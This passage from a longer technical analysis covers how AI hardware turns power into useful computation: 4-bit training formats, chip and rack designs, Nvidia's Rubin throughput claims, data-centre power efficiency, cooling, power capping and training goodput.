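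Training needs further precautions, because small errors can build up over many updates. Nvidia's researchers found that training failed when all the linear layers, which do most of the matrix multiplication, used 4 bits. They recommend keeping about 15% of these layers, mostly near the end of the model, at higher precision. Attention, embeddings and the master copy of the weights also stay at 16 or 32 bits.

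The other precautions concern how the remaining numbers are rounded:

- Weights share scaling factors in squares of 16 by 16. The forward and backward passes read the weights in different directions, and square blocks give both passes the same rounded values.
- Before the multiplications that compute weight updates, a random Hadamard transform spreads each outlier over 16 numbers. Applying it to both inputs leaves the product unchanged apart from rounding.
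- Gradients, the corrections that training computes, round at random. A value of 2.25 becomes 2 three times out of four and 3 otherwise, so the errors average out.

When the researchers removed these measures one at a time from a model with 12 billion parameters, its loss got worse each time.

### Experiments with 4-bit pretraining

With the full recipe, Nvidia's researchers trained the 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 62.58%, against 62.62% for the 8-bit model. It did worse on coding, scoring 56.7% against 59.5%, a gap the researchers suspect is noise.

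Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens gave a loss about 1.5% higher with NVFP4, and 2.5% higher with MXFP4, than 16-bit training did. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss.

That last result suggests that making up one percentage point of loss takes roughly 36% more tokens. If the same rate applied to NVFP4's remaining gap of 1.5%, matching 16-bit training would take about 1.6 times as many tokens. A training run that actually processed tokens four times as fast would still finish 2.5 times as fast as the 16-bit run, but one that was only slightly faster would take longer.

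The speedup from 4-bit training can be small in practice. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a model trained in NVFP4 on about 4.5 trillion tokens, with an end-to-end speedup of only about 20% over 16-bit training. If 4-bit multiplication ran four times as fast as 16-bit, a 20% speedup would mean that just 22% of the original running time was accelerated. The rest of the time goes to operations that stay at higher precision, to communication and to converting numbers between formats.

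The Dory team limited the loss of accuracy by switching to 16 bits for the last quarter of a planned 6 trillion tokens, when the learning rate falls. In Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter run, the gap widened at this stage, and using higher precision then reduced it. But the switch reduces the speedup over the whole run to about 14%, if a token takes equally long in both 16-bit stages.

Researchers don't yet know whether the loss gap grows with scale. In 2024, before NVFP4 appeared, Kumar and colleagues proposed a scaling law for precision that treats lower precision as a cut in the model's effective number of parameters. They fitted it to more than 465 training runs, with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters trained on up to 26 billion tokens. Nvidia's researchers leave scaling laws for the newer 4-bit formats to future work. Some tests of refinements to NVFP4 training are also small. *TetraJet-v2*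 (2025) covers models with about 70, 150 and 370 million parameters, trained on 52, 107 and 212 billion tokens respectively. Its largest run used less than a thousandth of the arithmetic of Nvidia's run with a 12-billion-parameter model.

### Trends per dollar and per watt

Estimates of long-term progress differ partly because they are based on different numerical precisions. The intervals below are 90% ranges. The annual rates for the 32-bit trends are calculated from doubling times in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023).

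| Measure | Precision | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per dollar | 32-bit | 2010–2023 | 39% | 27–54% |
| Speed per dollar | Bit-operations | 2023–2025 | 49% | 36–66% |
| Speed per watt | 32-bit | 2010–2023 | 26% | 23–29% |
| Speed per watt | 16-bit, tensor cores | To 2024 | 40% | Not given |

Epoch AI calculated the 49% trend by dividing the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant dollars. It measured performance in bit-operations, which are operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. Doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore leaves a chip's measured performance unchanged. Measured performance is still higher at low precision if the chip's speed increases by a larger factor than the number of bits decreases. The GB300, an upgraded Blackwell chip,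 does six times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 16, so it has 1.5 times as many bit-operations at 4 bits.

Performance per dollar rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 at its 2025 price, while the GB300 delivers 2.3 times as much. Part of the difference comes from pricing, because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's chips at what customers pay Nvidia.

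Whether Rubin keeps pace with the trend of 49% a year depends on its price. It has 3.5 times the GB200's bit-operations and arrives about two years later, so it would keep pace at any price up to about $59,000. But at $59,000 it would do hardly any more 16-bit operations per dollar than the GB200, so only developers who can use 8 or 4 bits would benefit much.

A comparison between chips can also include an unstated change of number format. Epoch AI finds that the H100 costs six times as much as the P100 of 2016 and does 17 times as much computation per dollar. At 16 bits, the H100 is about 47 times as fast as the P100, which does 21.2 trillion operations a second on Dally's chart. At six times the price, that is only about 8 times as much computation per dollar. The 17× figure therefore appears to compare the H100 at 8 bits with the P100 at 16.

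Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years for energy efficiency, which matches the 40% in its title. Epoch AI's 2026 overview also reports 40% a year but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to 29%. The chips in the table support the lower rate. From the A100 to the B200, 16-bit operations per joule rose 2.9× in four years, or about 30% a year. Rubin's specifications suggest that growth at this precision has since stalled.

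### How much room is left

Number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further. Even if 1-bit arithmetic worked as well as 4-bit, the two extra halvings would bring about 4×, at the usual 2× per halving. Dally also described number formats and complex instructions, the two largest items in his breakdown, as "largely mined out". He expects little from smaller transistors and more from sparsity, including skipping zeros in both a model's weights and the data that pass through it.

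Memory bandwidth limits how much of any further gain in arithmetic speed a chip can use. Between 2010 and 2023, bandwidth per chip doubled about every four years, while 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years. Bandwidth has since grown much faster, by 11× from the A100 to Rubin, but low-precision arithmetic has grown faster still. Numbers stored in fewer bits also take less time to fetch, so a fair comparison counts operations per number read from memory. An A100 working at 16 bits has to use each number in about 310 operations to keep its arithmetic units busy. An H100 at 8 bits needs about 590, a B200 at 4 bits about 630 and Rubin about 900, counting the space that scaling factors take up. Training can reuse numbers this often, but generating text for a few users cannot, so Rubin's extra arithmetic helps that work much less than its extra bandwidth does.

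How often a chip reuses data also helps explain a disagreement about energy in the National Academies' proceedings. Vivienne Sze of MIT said that moving data takes much more energy than computing, whereas Dally said that, after improvements in communication, computation used most of the energy. In Dally's older figures, reading a 32-bit number from external memory takes as much energy as about 140 multiplications and additions. Moving data therefore takes most of the energy when a chip uses each number only a few times, and arithmetic does when it uses each one several hundred times.

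Chips could still become much more energy efficient before reaching physical limits. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that CMOS, the transistor technology in today's chips, could reach about 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. They accounted for the energy needed to switch transistors and charge wires, and for the current that leaks through transistors. Rubin's rated speed and likely power imply about 1.9 × 10^13, or 240 times less. If efficiency improved by 30% to 40% a year, closing that gap would take 16 to 21 years, but the growth rates of the past decade relied on gains that are running out. AMD makes a more optimistic projection, reported by DataCenterNews, that its systems will do 20 times as much computation per watt in 2030 as in 2024. That requires improvement of 65% a year and depends on products that don't yet exist.

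One way to approach the physical limit is to lower the voltage, which also slows the chip. Dally describes a small Nvidia test chip that reached 95.6 trillion operations per joule on half-sparse 4-bit data, about ten times the H100's 8-bit efficiency. It did so at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its range, which extends to 1.05. Switching energy depends on the square of the voltage, so going from the top of the range to the bottom cuts it by a factor of about five. The clock speed also falls, from 1,760 megahertz to 152, so matching the throughput at the top of the range would take almost twelve times as much silicon. A developer with plenty of chips and little power might accept a milder version of that trade, but one short of chips would not.

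## What does a rack add beyond the chips in it?

A chip's ratings describe what it can do alone, but the largest models don't fit on one chip. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. In the MXFP4 format, each parameter takes 4.25 bits, including its share of the scaling factors, so the weights fill about 1,490 gigabytes. A server with eight B200 chips has 1,536 gigabytes, which leaves almost no room for users' KV caches. Developers therefore have to spread Kimi K3 over more than one such server, as Quilici, Shan and Ibarra point out in *AgentX* (2026), SemiAnalysis's introduction to its benchmark of the same name. The chips then have to exchange data for every token, so the speed of the links between them matters.

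### Ways to split a model

With tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of every weight matrix. All the chips work on the same token at once, and they have to add up their partial results, usually twice per layer. In a model with 60 layers, that means 120 exchanges for every token.

With pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few complete layers and passes its results to the next chip. This needs much less communication. But each token still goes through every layer in turn, so extra chips let the system handle more tokens at once without making any one user's text appear faster.

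Expert parallelism splits a mixture-of-experts model across chips by placing different experts on each one. At every layer, a token's data travels to the chips that hold its chosen experts and back. The chosen experts vary from token to token, so any chip may need to reach any other. Nvidia cites this traffic as one of the main reasons for linking all 72 chips in its racks directly.

Developers often use these methods together. According to Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, the links between chips limit training more than inference, because in training, chips that hold copies of the same weights also have to combine their corrections to those weights.

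### From eight chips to 72

A scale-up domain is a group of chips joined by links fast enough for them to work almost as one. Until recently, this was usually a server with eight chips. Nvidia's NVL72 racks extend it to 72, using links called NVLink and switches that connect every pair of chips. By Nvidia's current specifications, a Rubin chip can send 1.5 terabytes a second over NVLink and receive as much. It can send only 15% as much, or 0.225 terabytes a second, over the network to other racks.

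Suppose a model represents each token by 7,000 numbers and sends it to eight experts in each of 60 layers. Each number takes one byte on the way to the experts and two on the way back, so a token creates 168 kilobytes of traffic per layer, or about 10 megabytes in total. At 160 tokens a second for each user, the system has 6.25 milliseconds per token, or about 104 microseconds per layer. The table assumes that the experts are spread evenly over 72 chips and that each chip handles 64 users.

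| | Nine 8-chip servers | One 72-chip rack |
|---|---|---|
| Expert traffic that crosses the slow network | 89% | None |
| Time for expert traffic, per layer | 42 microseconds | 7 microseconds |
| Share of the time available | 41% | 7% |

In the example, the servers have the same network speed as the rack. But in Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet, an eight-chip Rubin server has only half the rack's network speed per chip. At that speed, network traffic would leave little time for anything else. Software can reduce the traffic, for instance by sending one copy of a token to each server and duplicating it there.

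A larger domain also pools memory bandwidth. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 850 gigabytes at 4.25 bits each. When hundreds of people use it at once, their tokens together use nearly every expert, so the chips have to read almost all the weights at each step. Nvidia now lists 19.2 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth for each Rubin chip (it listed 22 in June). At that rate, eight chips would need 5.5 of the 6.25 milliseconds to read the weights, while 72 chips sharing the weights would need 0.6.

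The alternative is to run nine copies of the model on nine groups of eight chips. Those copies would take up 7.7 of the rack's 20.7 terabytes of memory, compared with 0.85 for a single copy. Running a single copy therefore frees a third of the rack's memory, which can hold KV caches for more users.

Zhao and Liu find that memory capacity and bandwidth usually limit inference before the links do, though wide tensor and expert parallelism brings the links close to their limit. That fits the example, where the links matter mainly because they let 72 chips store and read one set of weights together.

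Racks also do better in tests on large models. Nvidia reports that, on AgentX, GB300 racks deliver up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as eight-chip H200 servers with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much with Kimi K3, whose weights don't fit in one H200 server. Some of the gap isn't due to the rack, because the GB300 is a newer chip with 4-bit arithmetic, and Quilici and colleagues note that developers had not tuned Kimi K3's software for the H200's generation.

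A rack can be worse value than a server for a smaller model. MiniMax M3 has 432 billion parameters, which take up about 230 gigabytes at 4.25 bits each, and it ran best with tensor parallelism across just two B300 chips. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* reports that B200 and B300 servers did more work per dollar than GB200 and GB300 racks. The program that assigns requests to chips became a bottleneck in the racks, and nobody had tuned kernels for spreading this model across many chips. Without those kernels, the racks' performance did not make up for their higher cost of ownership.

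### Other rack designs

Google's TPU v7 pods join up to 9,216 chips, but each chip has direct links to only six neighbours. The chips form a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, and optical switches connect blocks of 64 chips into larger grids. Data for a distant chip has to pass through the chips in between. In a grid of 8 by 8 by 8 chips, the average message crosses six links and takes up capacity on each.

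This layout suits large training runs, where chips can add up their results by passing them from neighbour to neighbour, and a job can use thousands of chips without using the slower data-centre network. It suits expert traffic less well, because that traffic can go anywhere in the grid. However, messages between TPUs start quickly. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that the delay on Blackwell's NVLink is several times as long. Rubin shortens it by cutting the number of back-and-forth messages per transfer.

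Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX rack gives up memory capacity for speed. It holds 256 chips, which Nvidia obtained in a $20 billion deal with the chip designer Groq. Each chip has about 500 megabytes of on-chip memory and no high-bandwidth memory. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* gives the rack's total memory bandwidth as 40,000 terabytes a second, about 29 times that of a Vera Rubin NVL72. Its total memory is 128 gigabytes, less than 1% of the NVL72's.

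The LPX rack is best at producing text quickly for a few users. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B with a context of 100,000 tokens, about four times the speed of the next-fastest public service. The comparison favours LPX because it handled one request at a time, while the other services were shared. Gemma also fits easily in one rack, whereas Kimi K3's weights would fill about twelve. For models that large, Nvidia pairs LPX with NVL72 racks, and the two kinds of chip jointly compute every layer for each output token, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin opens Agentic AI frontier*.

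### Nvidia's 30× result

In August 2026 Nvidia announced that Vera Rubin NVL72 delivers up to 30 times as much throughput per megawatt as GB300 NVL72 on agentic coding. Both racks have 72 chips, so the gain reflects the combined effect of newer chips, links and software. Nvidia measured the gain itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result when Koparkar (2026) presented it in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*.

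The model was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. AgentX replays recorded sessions of the coding agent Claude Code, including the pauses while the agent runs tools. In SemiAnalysis's runs with this model, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, and a tenth of requests had more than 272,000 input tokens. The 30× figure applies when each user receives 160 tokens a second.

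Outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from software, because Nvidia's technical post does not name the software behind the Rubin result. The strongest GB300 entries that SemiAnalysis published that month used Nvidia's Dynamo and TensorRT-LLM programs. These entries ran prefill, which reads the input, and decode, which produces the output, on separate chips, and some spread the experts over 32 chips for decode.

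The hardware alone improved far less than 30×. The table compares Rubin with GB300, assuming a power of 1,400 watts for GB300 and 1,800 to 2,300 watts for Rubin.

| | Ratio per chip | Ratio per watt |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit FLOP/s, dense | 2.3× | 1.4–1.8× |
| 8-bit FLOP/s, dense | 3.5× | 2.1–2.7× |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4× | 1.5–1.9× |
| NVLink bandwidth | 1.7× | 1.0–1.3× |
| Memory capacity | 1× | 0.6–0.8× |

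Hardware that is twice as fast can serve far more than twice as many users if the older system is close to its speed limit. Part of the time for each token is fixed, because the chips have to read the weights and exchange messages regardless of the number of users. The rest grows with the number of users, since each has a separate KV cache to read. Suppose the older system needs a fixed 6 milliseconds per token plus 0.05 milliseconds for each user, and the newer one needs half as much of both.

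| Tokens per second for each user | Time per token | Users on older system | Users on newer system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 ms | 280 | 680 | 2.4× |
| 100 | 10 ms | 80 | 280 | 3.5× |
| 160 | 6.25 ms | 5 | 130 | 26× |

These figures are invented, but GB300 does seem to have been near its limit. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput*, Nvidia's chart shows Blackwell staying below 180 tokens a second per user, while Rubin reaches about 280.

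Ibarra and colleagues found a similar pattern with DeepSeek R1, an older and smaller model, on single requests of 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as GB300 at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, about four times as many at 200, and 5.4 times as many at 300, the highest speed GB300 could reach. The cloud company CoreWeave measured Rubin's results on a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis did not verify them.

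Old software on the baseline system can also inflate a ratio. CoreWeave announced a tenfold gain per megawatt over GB200 on DeepSeek R1, but Ibarra and colleagues note that the company's GB200 figures dated from 2025. Software for a new model can improve even faster. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a hundredfold improvement in 26 days.

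In November, Nvidia (2026) published a second comparison, which used Kimi K3 and required at least 50 tokens a second per user, counting the wait for the first token. Rubin produced 11 times as many tokens per kilowatt as GB300, though the benchmark's organisers had not yet verified this provisional result. Each Rubin chip produced 28 times as many tokens as a GB300 chip but accounted for 2.5 times as much power. The 32 Rubin chips handled 1,024 requests at once, while the 48 GB300 chips handled 48, or one each, so the GB300 system spent most of its capacity on the fixed work.

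### What a buyer should expect

Rubin's 30× gain is for very fast service of large models with long contexts, which GB300 could barely provide and Rubin makes practical. A buyer with slower work should plan for a gain closer to 2×. Suppose a company uses a tenth of its power to serve agents at 160 tokens a second and the rest for work where Rubin is twice as efficient. Moving everything to Rubin would cut its power use to 0.1/30 + 0.9/2, or 45% of its current level, an overall gain of 2.2×.

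Gains in training are also modest. Nvidia (2026) reports that Rubin did between 1.4 and 2 times as much work per chip as GB300 on seven training benchmarks. The largest gain was on DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. 1,024 Rubin chips trained it to the benchmark's target in 4.14 minutes, while the same number of GB300s took 8.03 minutes. Rubin has a higher rated power, so per watt it did between slightly less than GB300 and about 1.6 times as much.

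Nvidia also announced up to 35 times lower cost per token. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running a Rubin chip costs $3.57 an hour, compared with $2.36 for a GB300. In their comparison, Rubin's advantage was 5× per dollar and 5.4× per megawatt when users received 300 tokens a second. The cost gain could exceed the energy gain only with different prices or at a different speed.

### Power, cooling and failures

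Putting 72 chips close together concentrates their heat. The power figure in Nvidia's November test was about 101 kilowatts for 32 Rubin chips, which implies roughly 227 kilowatts for a full rack. Racks for the next version, Rubin Ultra, will draw 600 kilowatts, according to Peake. Vera Rubin racks have no fans and are cooled entirely by liquid, so an owner can't install them in a hall built for air-cooled servers without modifying it.

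In a larger domain, one fault can also stop more chips. If each chip works 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, all eight chips in a server are working 99.2% of the time, but all 72 in a rack only 93%. An operator can spread the model over 64 chips and keep eight as spares, but this leaves 11% of the rack idle when no chip has failed. Spare chips don't help if the shared links fail. Ibarra and colleagues report that the copper backplane, which carries NVLink traffic between the chips, had many reliability problems when GB200 racks first went into production.

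Nvidia has tried to make Rubin racks easier to repair. Its June datasheet describes trays without cables, software that routes traffic around faulty links, and switch trays that technicians can replace while the rack is running. The datasheet gives no failure rates, so buyers can't yet calculate how many spare chips they will need.

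## How much computing does a data centre get from each megawatt?

A data centre's chips get less than half of the power the site draws. Cooling uses some of it, some is lost as heat on its way from the grid, and the chips share the rest with other equipment. Epoch AI estimated this split at peak power for a data centre with Nvidia's GB200 racks.

| Point in the chain | Power left from 100 MW | Where the rest went |
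|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 100 MW | – |
| All computing equipment | 71 MW | Cooling, lighting and electrical losses |
| Servers | 63 MW | Switches between servers, management computers |
| Accelerators | 41 MW | Host processors, links and storage inside the servers |

Each megawatt thus supplies about 410 kilowatts to accelerators, enough for 341 GB200 chips at 1,200 watts each. Together, the chips are rated at about 8.5 × 10^17 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and at 40% MFU they perform 3.4 × 10^17 useful operations a second. Operators can get more computing from each megawatt by delivering more of the power to the chips and running them for more hours of the year.

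### Power usage effectiveness

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment, and it covers only the first step in the table. With a 100-megawatt connection, a PUE of 1.5 leaves 67 megawatts for equipment and a PUE of 1.1 leaves 91, a gain of 1.36×. A perfect PUE of 1.0 would leave all 100, so an operator who has reached 1.1 can gain at most another 1.1×.

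The industry made most of its progress early. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average PUE of 1.52, compared with 2.50 in 2007 and 1.65 in 2014. The share of power reaching the equipment therefore rose by about 52% in the first seven years and by only 9% in the next twelve. The early gains came from cheap measures, such as separating hot and cold air and supplying warmer air. Since then the average has improved mainly because companies have built more efficient sites, though many old ones remain open.

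That average counts a small server hall as much as a giant campus. Weighted by capacity, it falls to 1.36, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026). The largest cloud companies do better still. Amazon's *Sustainability Report 2025 AWS Summary* gives 1.14 for its cloud business, and Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives 1.09. AI developers mostly started out in modern data centres like these. Mytton argues in *AI data center energy in 2026* that they therefore can't repeat the savings other companies made by leaving inefficient server rooms.

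These figures are annual averages, but a grid connection has to cover the hottest day, when cooling needs the most power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. A megawatt supports 398 GB200s at a peak PUE of 1.2, compared with 341 at 1.4. Average PUE is still the better guide to an operator's electricity bill.

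### What PUE leaves out

PUE counts all the power used inside a server as useful, including the power for its fans. Suppose a hall's equipment draws 100 kilowatts, including 10 for fans, and the building uses another 20, for a PUE of 1.2. If the owner removes the fans and nothing else changes, total power falls from 120 kilowatts to 110. But the PUE rises to 1.22, because the same 20 kilowatts of overhead is now divided by 90 instead of 100.

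PUE also counts most conversion losses as power for computing equipment. Power arrives at thousands of volts of alternating current (AC), and a chip needs less than one volt of direct current (DC). Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, put the losses at 2–3% in distribution, 2–4% in the uninterruptible power supply (the battery system that bridges outages), 4–6% in the rack's power supplies and 8–12% in the voltage regulators beside the chip. After all four stages, 77–85% of the power reaches the chip. The rack supplies and regulators alone lose 12–17% of the power that PUE attributes to computing. At a site with a PUE of 1.1, that loss may exceed all the overhead that PUE does show.

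Idle chips barely affect PUE either. If an idle chip draws a quarter of its full power and half the chips in a hall have no work, each useful operation takes 25% more energy than in a full hall, even if PUE stays at 1.1. An operator can also lower PUE by evaporating water instead of running chillers. Koomey's *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, which Amazon's cloud business funded, found that seven of the twenty largest operators don't publish their rate of water use, so outsiders can't check how far those operators trade water for a lower PUE.

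### Liquid cooling

Air carries little heat per litre, so an air-cooled hall needs powerful fans and often chillers, which work like large refrigerators. With direct liquid cooling, coolant runs through metal plates on the chips. The coolant carries far more heat per litre than air and can be warmer and still cool the chips, so in many climates outside air can cool the liquid for much of the year without a chiller.

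*From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) puts cooling at as much as 10–20% of a data centre's power. Amazon reports that its liquid cooling cuts the energy used for mechanical cooling by up to 50% at peak demand, which determines how many chips a grid connection can support. Suppose a 100-megawatt site uses 80 megawatts for equipment, 15 for cooling and 5 for other overheads. Halving the cooling needed per megawatt of equipment would make room for 86.5 megawatts of equipment, a gain of 8%. Savings on server fans would add to that gain.

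### Higher-voltage distribution

Power is voltage times current, so a one-megawatt rack needs about 20,000 amperes at 48 volts and 1,250 at 800 volts. The heat lost in a cable grows with the square of the current, so the higher voltage would cut the loss in the same cable by a factor of nearly 280. In practice, designers use much of this benefit to make the copper thinner.

Distributing 800-volt DC through the building also removes some conversions between AC and DC. NVIDIA claims this improves end-to-end efficiency by up to 5%. Converting 800 volts directly to the chip's 12-volt supply is about 1% more efficient than a multistage design and takes up 26% less space near the chip, according to *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026). These figures come from designers, not from a working fleet. Huntington and Tu acknowledge in *800 VDC Architecture* that AC is still the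 default for NVIDIA's racks. The equipment that supplies whole rows of racks is scheduled for 2027, according to NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*.

The larger benefit of higher voltage may be denser racks. Huntington and Tu expect the present 54-volt design to reach 570 kilowatts per rack with liquid-cooled power supplies, and Rubin Ultra racks will need slightly more than that. Without higher voltage, Nvidia would have trouble putting more chips close enough together to connect them with NVLink's short copper cables.

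### More chips than the connection could power at once

Data centres seldom use all the power they have reserved. Epoch AI estimates that AI sites use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. An operator can therefore install more chips than the connection could power at full load, and slow some of them down when total power use nears the limit.

Slowing a chip cuts its power use by a larger percentage than its speed, because a lower clock speed also permits a lower voltage. If capping each chip at 80% of full power reduced its speed by 8%, the same power connection could run 125 chips instead of 100 and do 15% more work. The operator would have to buy 25% more chips.

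Microsoft researchers simulated this method in 2023, using power patterns from the company's own clusters, and found room for 30% more inference servers with little loss of performance. Training leaves less room, because its chips tend to reach peak power together. Microsoft's *The yield imperative* describes a version already in use on the company's Cobalt server processors, where software caps the power of each customer's virtual machine. It doesn't give a figure for the gain.

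Nvidia's plans for Rubin may also rely on capping. Mughees and colleagues put a Vera Rubin rack at 190 to 230 kilowatts, or roughly 2,600 to 3,200 watts for each of its 72 chips, excluding cooling. Nvidia's plan for a 100-megawatt site allows only 2,500 watts per chip, including cooling, so Nvidia probably assumes the racks will run below their maximum power.

### Smoothing the power swings of training

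In training, thousands of chips compute at the same time, then pause together to exchange results. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 50,000-GPU job that draws 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. These swings can take milliseconds, while a fast gas turbine may change its output by only 10 to 20 megawatts a minute. Grid operators have refused some new data centres partly for this reason.

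The simplest remedy is to have the chips do pointless arithmetic during pauses. If the job in the example paused for a fifth of the time, its average draw would be 29.4 megawatts, and holding it at 35 megawatts would use 19% more energy for no extra training. Capacitors waste much less energy but store little. The power supplies that Huntington and Tu describe store 1,200 joules each, enough for about 66 milliseconds at their full power of 18.3 kilowatts.

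Batteries can cover longer pauses. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that combines a battery with a passive filter and spreads a sudden 80% drop in a rack's power over tens of seconds. It needs no change to the training software. With enough storage, an operator could in principle size the connection for the average of 29.4 megawatts instead of the peak of 35, and so run up to 19% more chips per megawatt of connection. Jensen and colleagues did not test this, and the gain would shrink if the pauses were shorter.

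Reducing demand when needed can also help a site get connected to the grid. Song and colleagues cite an analysis of the US grid in which curtailing 0.25% of demand makes room for 76 gigawatts of new load, about a tenth of the country's current peak. Curtailment makes more power available but does not raise the work done per megawatt.

### Time lost to failures

A chip with power still does nothing useful if its job has crashed. Goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on steps that survive, measures this loss. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state. After a failure, engineers or software replace the faulty part, load the last checkpoint and repeat the steps since then. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so

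**goodput ≈ 1 − s/T − (T/2 + r)/M**

where s is the pause to save a checkpoint, T the time between checkpoints, r the time to restart and M the average time between failures.

Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 model provides a realistic value for M. Over 54 days, a job on 16,384 H100s had 466 interruptions. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every 3.1 hours. Meta traced about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The rate works out at one unexpected interruption per chip every 5.8 years, so individual chips were not especially unreliable. Meta still kept effective training time above 90%, so an interruption took less than 17 minutes of training time on average.

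If a cluster fails as often as Meta's, pauses for 30 seconds every 30 minutes to save a checkpoint, and takes 10 minutes to restart, its goodput is about 85%. Saving more often reduces the work lost in each failure but adds pauses. The best interval is roughly the square root of twice the pause multiplied by the average time between failures. Here that is 14 minutes, which raises goodput to 87%. With a 5-second pause, a 3-minute restart and a checkpoint every 6 minutes, goodput reaches 95%, and the cluster does 12% more useful work than it did with the original settings.

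Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes a way to avoid most of the restart. When some chips fail, the rest carry on at about 97% of full speed while the failed group recovers, so an interruption lasts tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more. Google's chips spent 93.4% of the run computing, but about 4.5% of the steps were repeats or later discarded, which leaves about 89% of the run as useful computing. ByteDance reported an effective training time of 97% in 2025 for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. Beam's 77%, reported in 2026, was much lower. The companies count lost time somewhat differently, but the range suggests that good recovery software can still give a developer that lacks it 10% to 25% more useful computing.

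Larger clusters make the problem harder. At Meta's failure rate per chip, a job on 100,000 chips would fail about every 30 minutes. Even with the faster tools in the example, its goodput would be only about 80%.

### Filling idle hours

Goodput for a training run leaves out the hours when a chip has no job. *From Chips to Grids*, a study of AI and energy by the European think tank interface, reports that typical utilisation is often only 30–40% in clusters that many clients share. Epoch AI's higher figure of 60–80% measures power, which idle chips also draw. If chips drew full power when busy and a quarter of that when idle, an average of 70% would mean that they were busy 60% of the time.

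Some of this spare capacity is deliberate, because a company needs enough chips to serve requests at the busiest hour, and people send fewer at night. It can then use the spare chips for training, research and batch jobs that can wait until morning, such as processing documents or generating training data.

DeepSeek uses servers for research and training when inference doesn't need them. In 2025, the company reported that its inference system used up to 278 servers of eight GPUs each over one 24-hour period, and about 227 on average. The difference, 18% of the peak, was available for research and training. If those servers would otherwise have stood idle, using them this way would have raised the fleet's busy hours by 23%.

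Moving chips between jobs takes time, because a server has to load a different model and a training job has to save its state before it gives up chips. A large run also needs chips on the same fast network rather than scattered spares. Operators keep some capacity free for failures and sudden demand. Packing jobs onto machines more efficiently recovers smaller amounts. Google, for example, recovered 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity with a scheduling rule found by its AlphaEvolve system.

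### Which gains can recur

PUE, conversion efficiency, goodput and busy hours all have fixed limits, so a company can't keep repeating the gains from improving them. Suppose a site has a peak PUE of 1.2, its chips have jobs 60% of the time, and 90% of that time produces work that isn't lost. Perfecting all three, which no operator could do, would raise output by 1.2 × 1.67 × 1.11, or about 2.2×. New AI capacity, growing at 2.5× a year, increases by the same factor in about ten months.

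Capping power also has limits, because each further cut saves less once a chip nears its minimum voltage. New chips, by contrast, can get more computing from the same megawatt with every generation, as long as their work per watt keeps improving. Each new rack design can also reduce the power used by host processors and links, which took more than a third of the servers' power in the GB200 example.

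Reliability work has to be repeated as jobs grow, because a job on six times as many chips fails about six times as often. Developers must keep shortening checkpoints and restarts just to maintain goodput.

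## How do kernels and training software turn peak speed into useful work?

A chip that has power, a job and no faults still does much less useful arithmetic than its rated peak. Beam's average MFU was 18% even though its chips were working most of the time. The losses come from kernels that wait for data, chips that wait for one another, and operations that the fastest arithmetic units can't do.

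Engineers estimate the first kind of loss with the roofline model, which compares how fast a chip can calculate with how fast it can move data:

**attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × FLOP per byte)**

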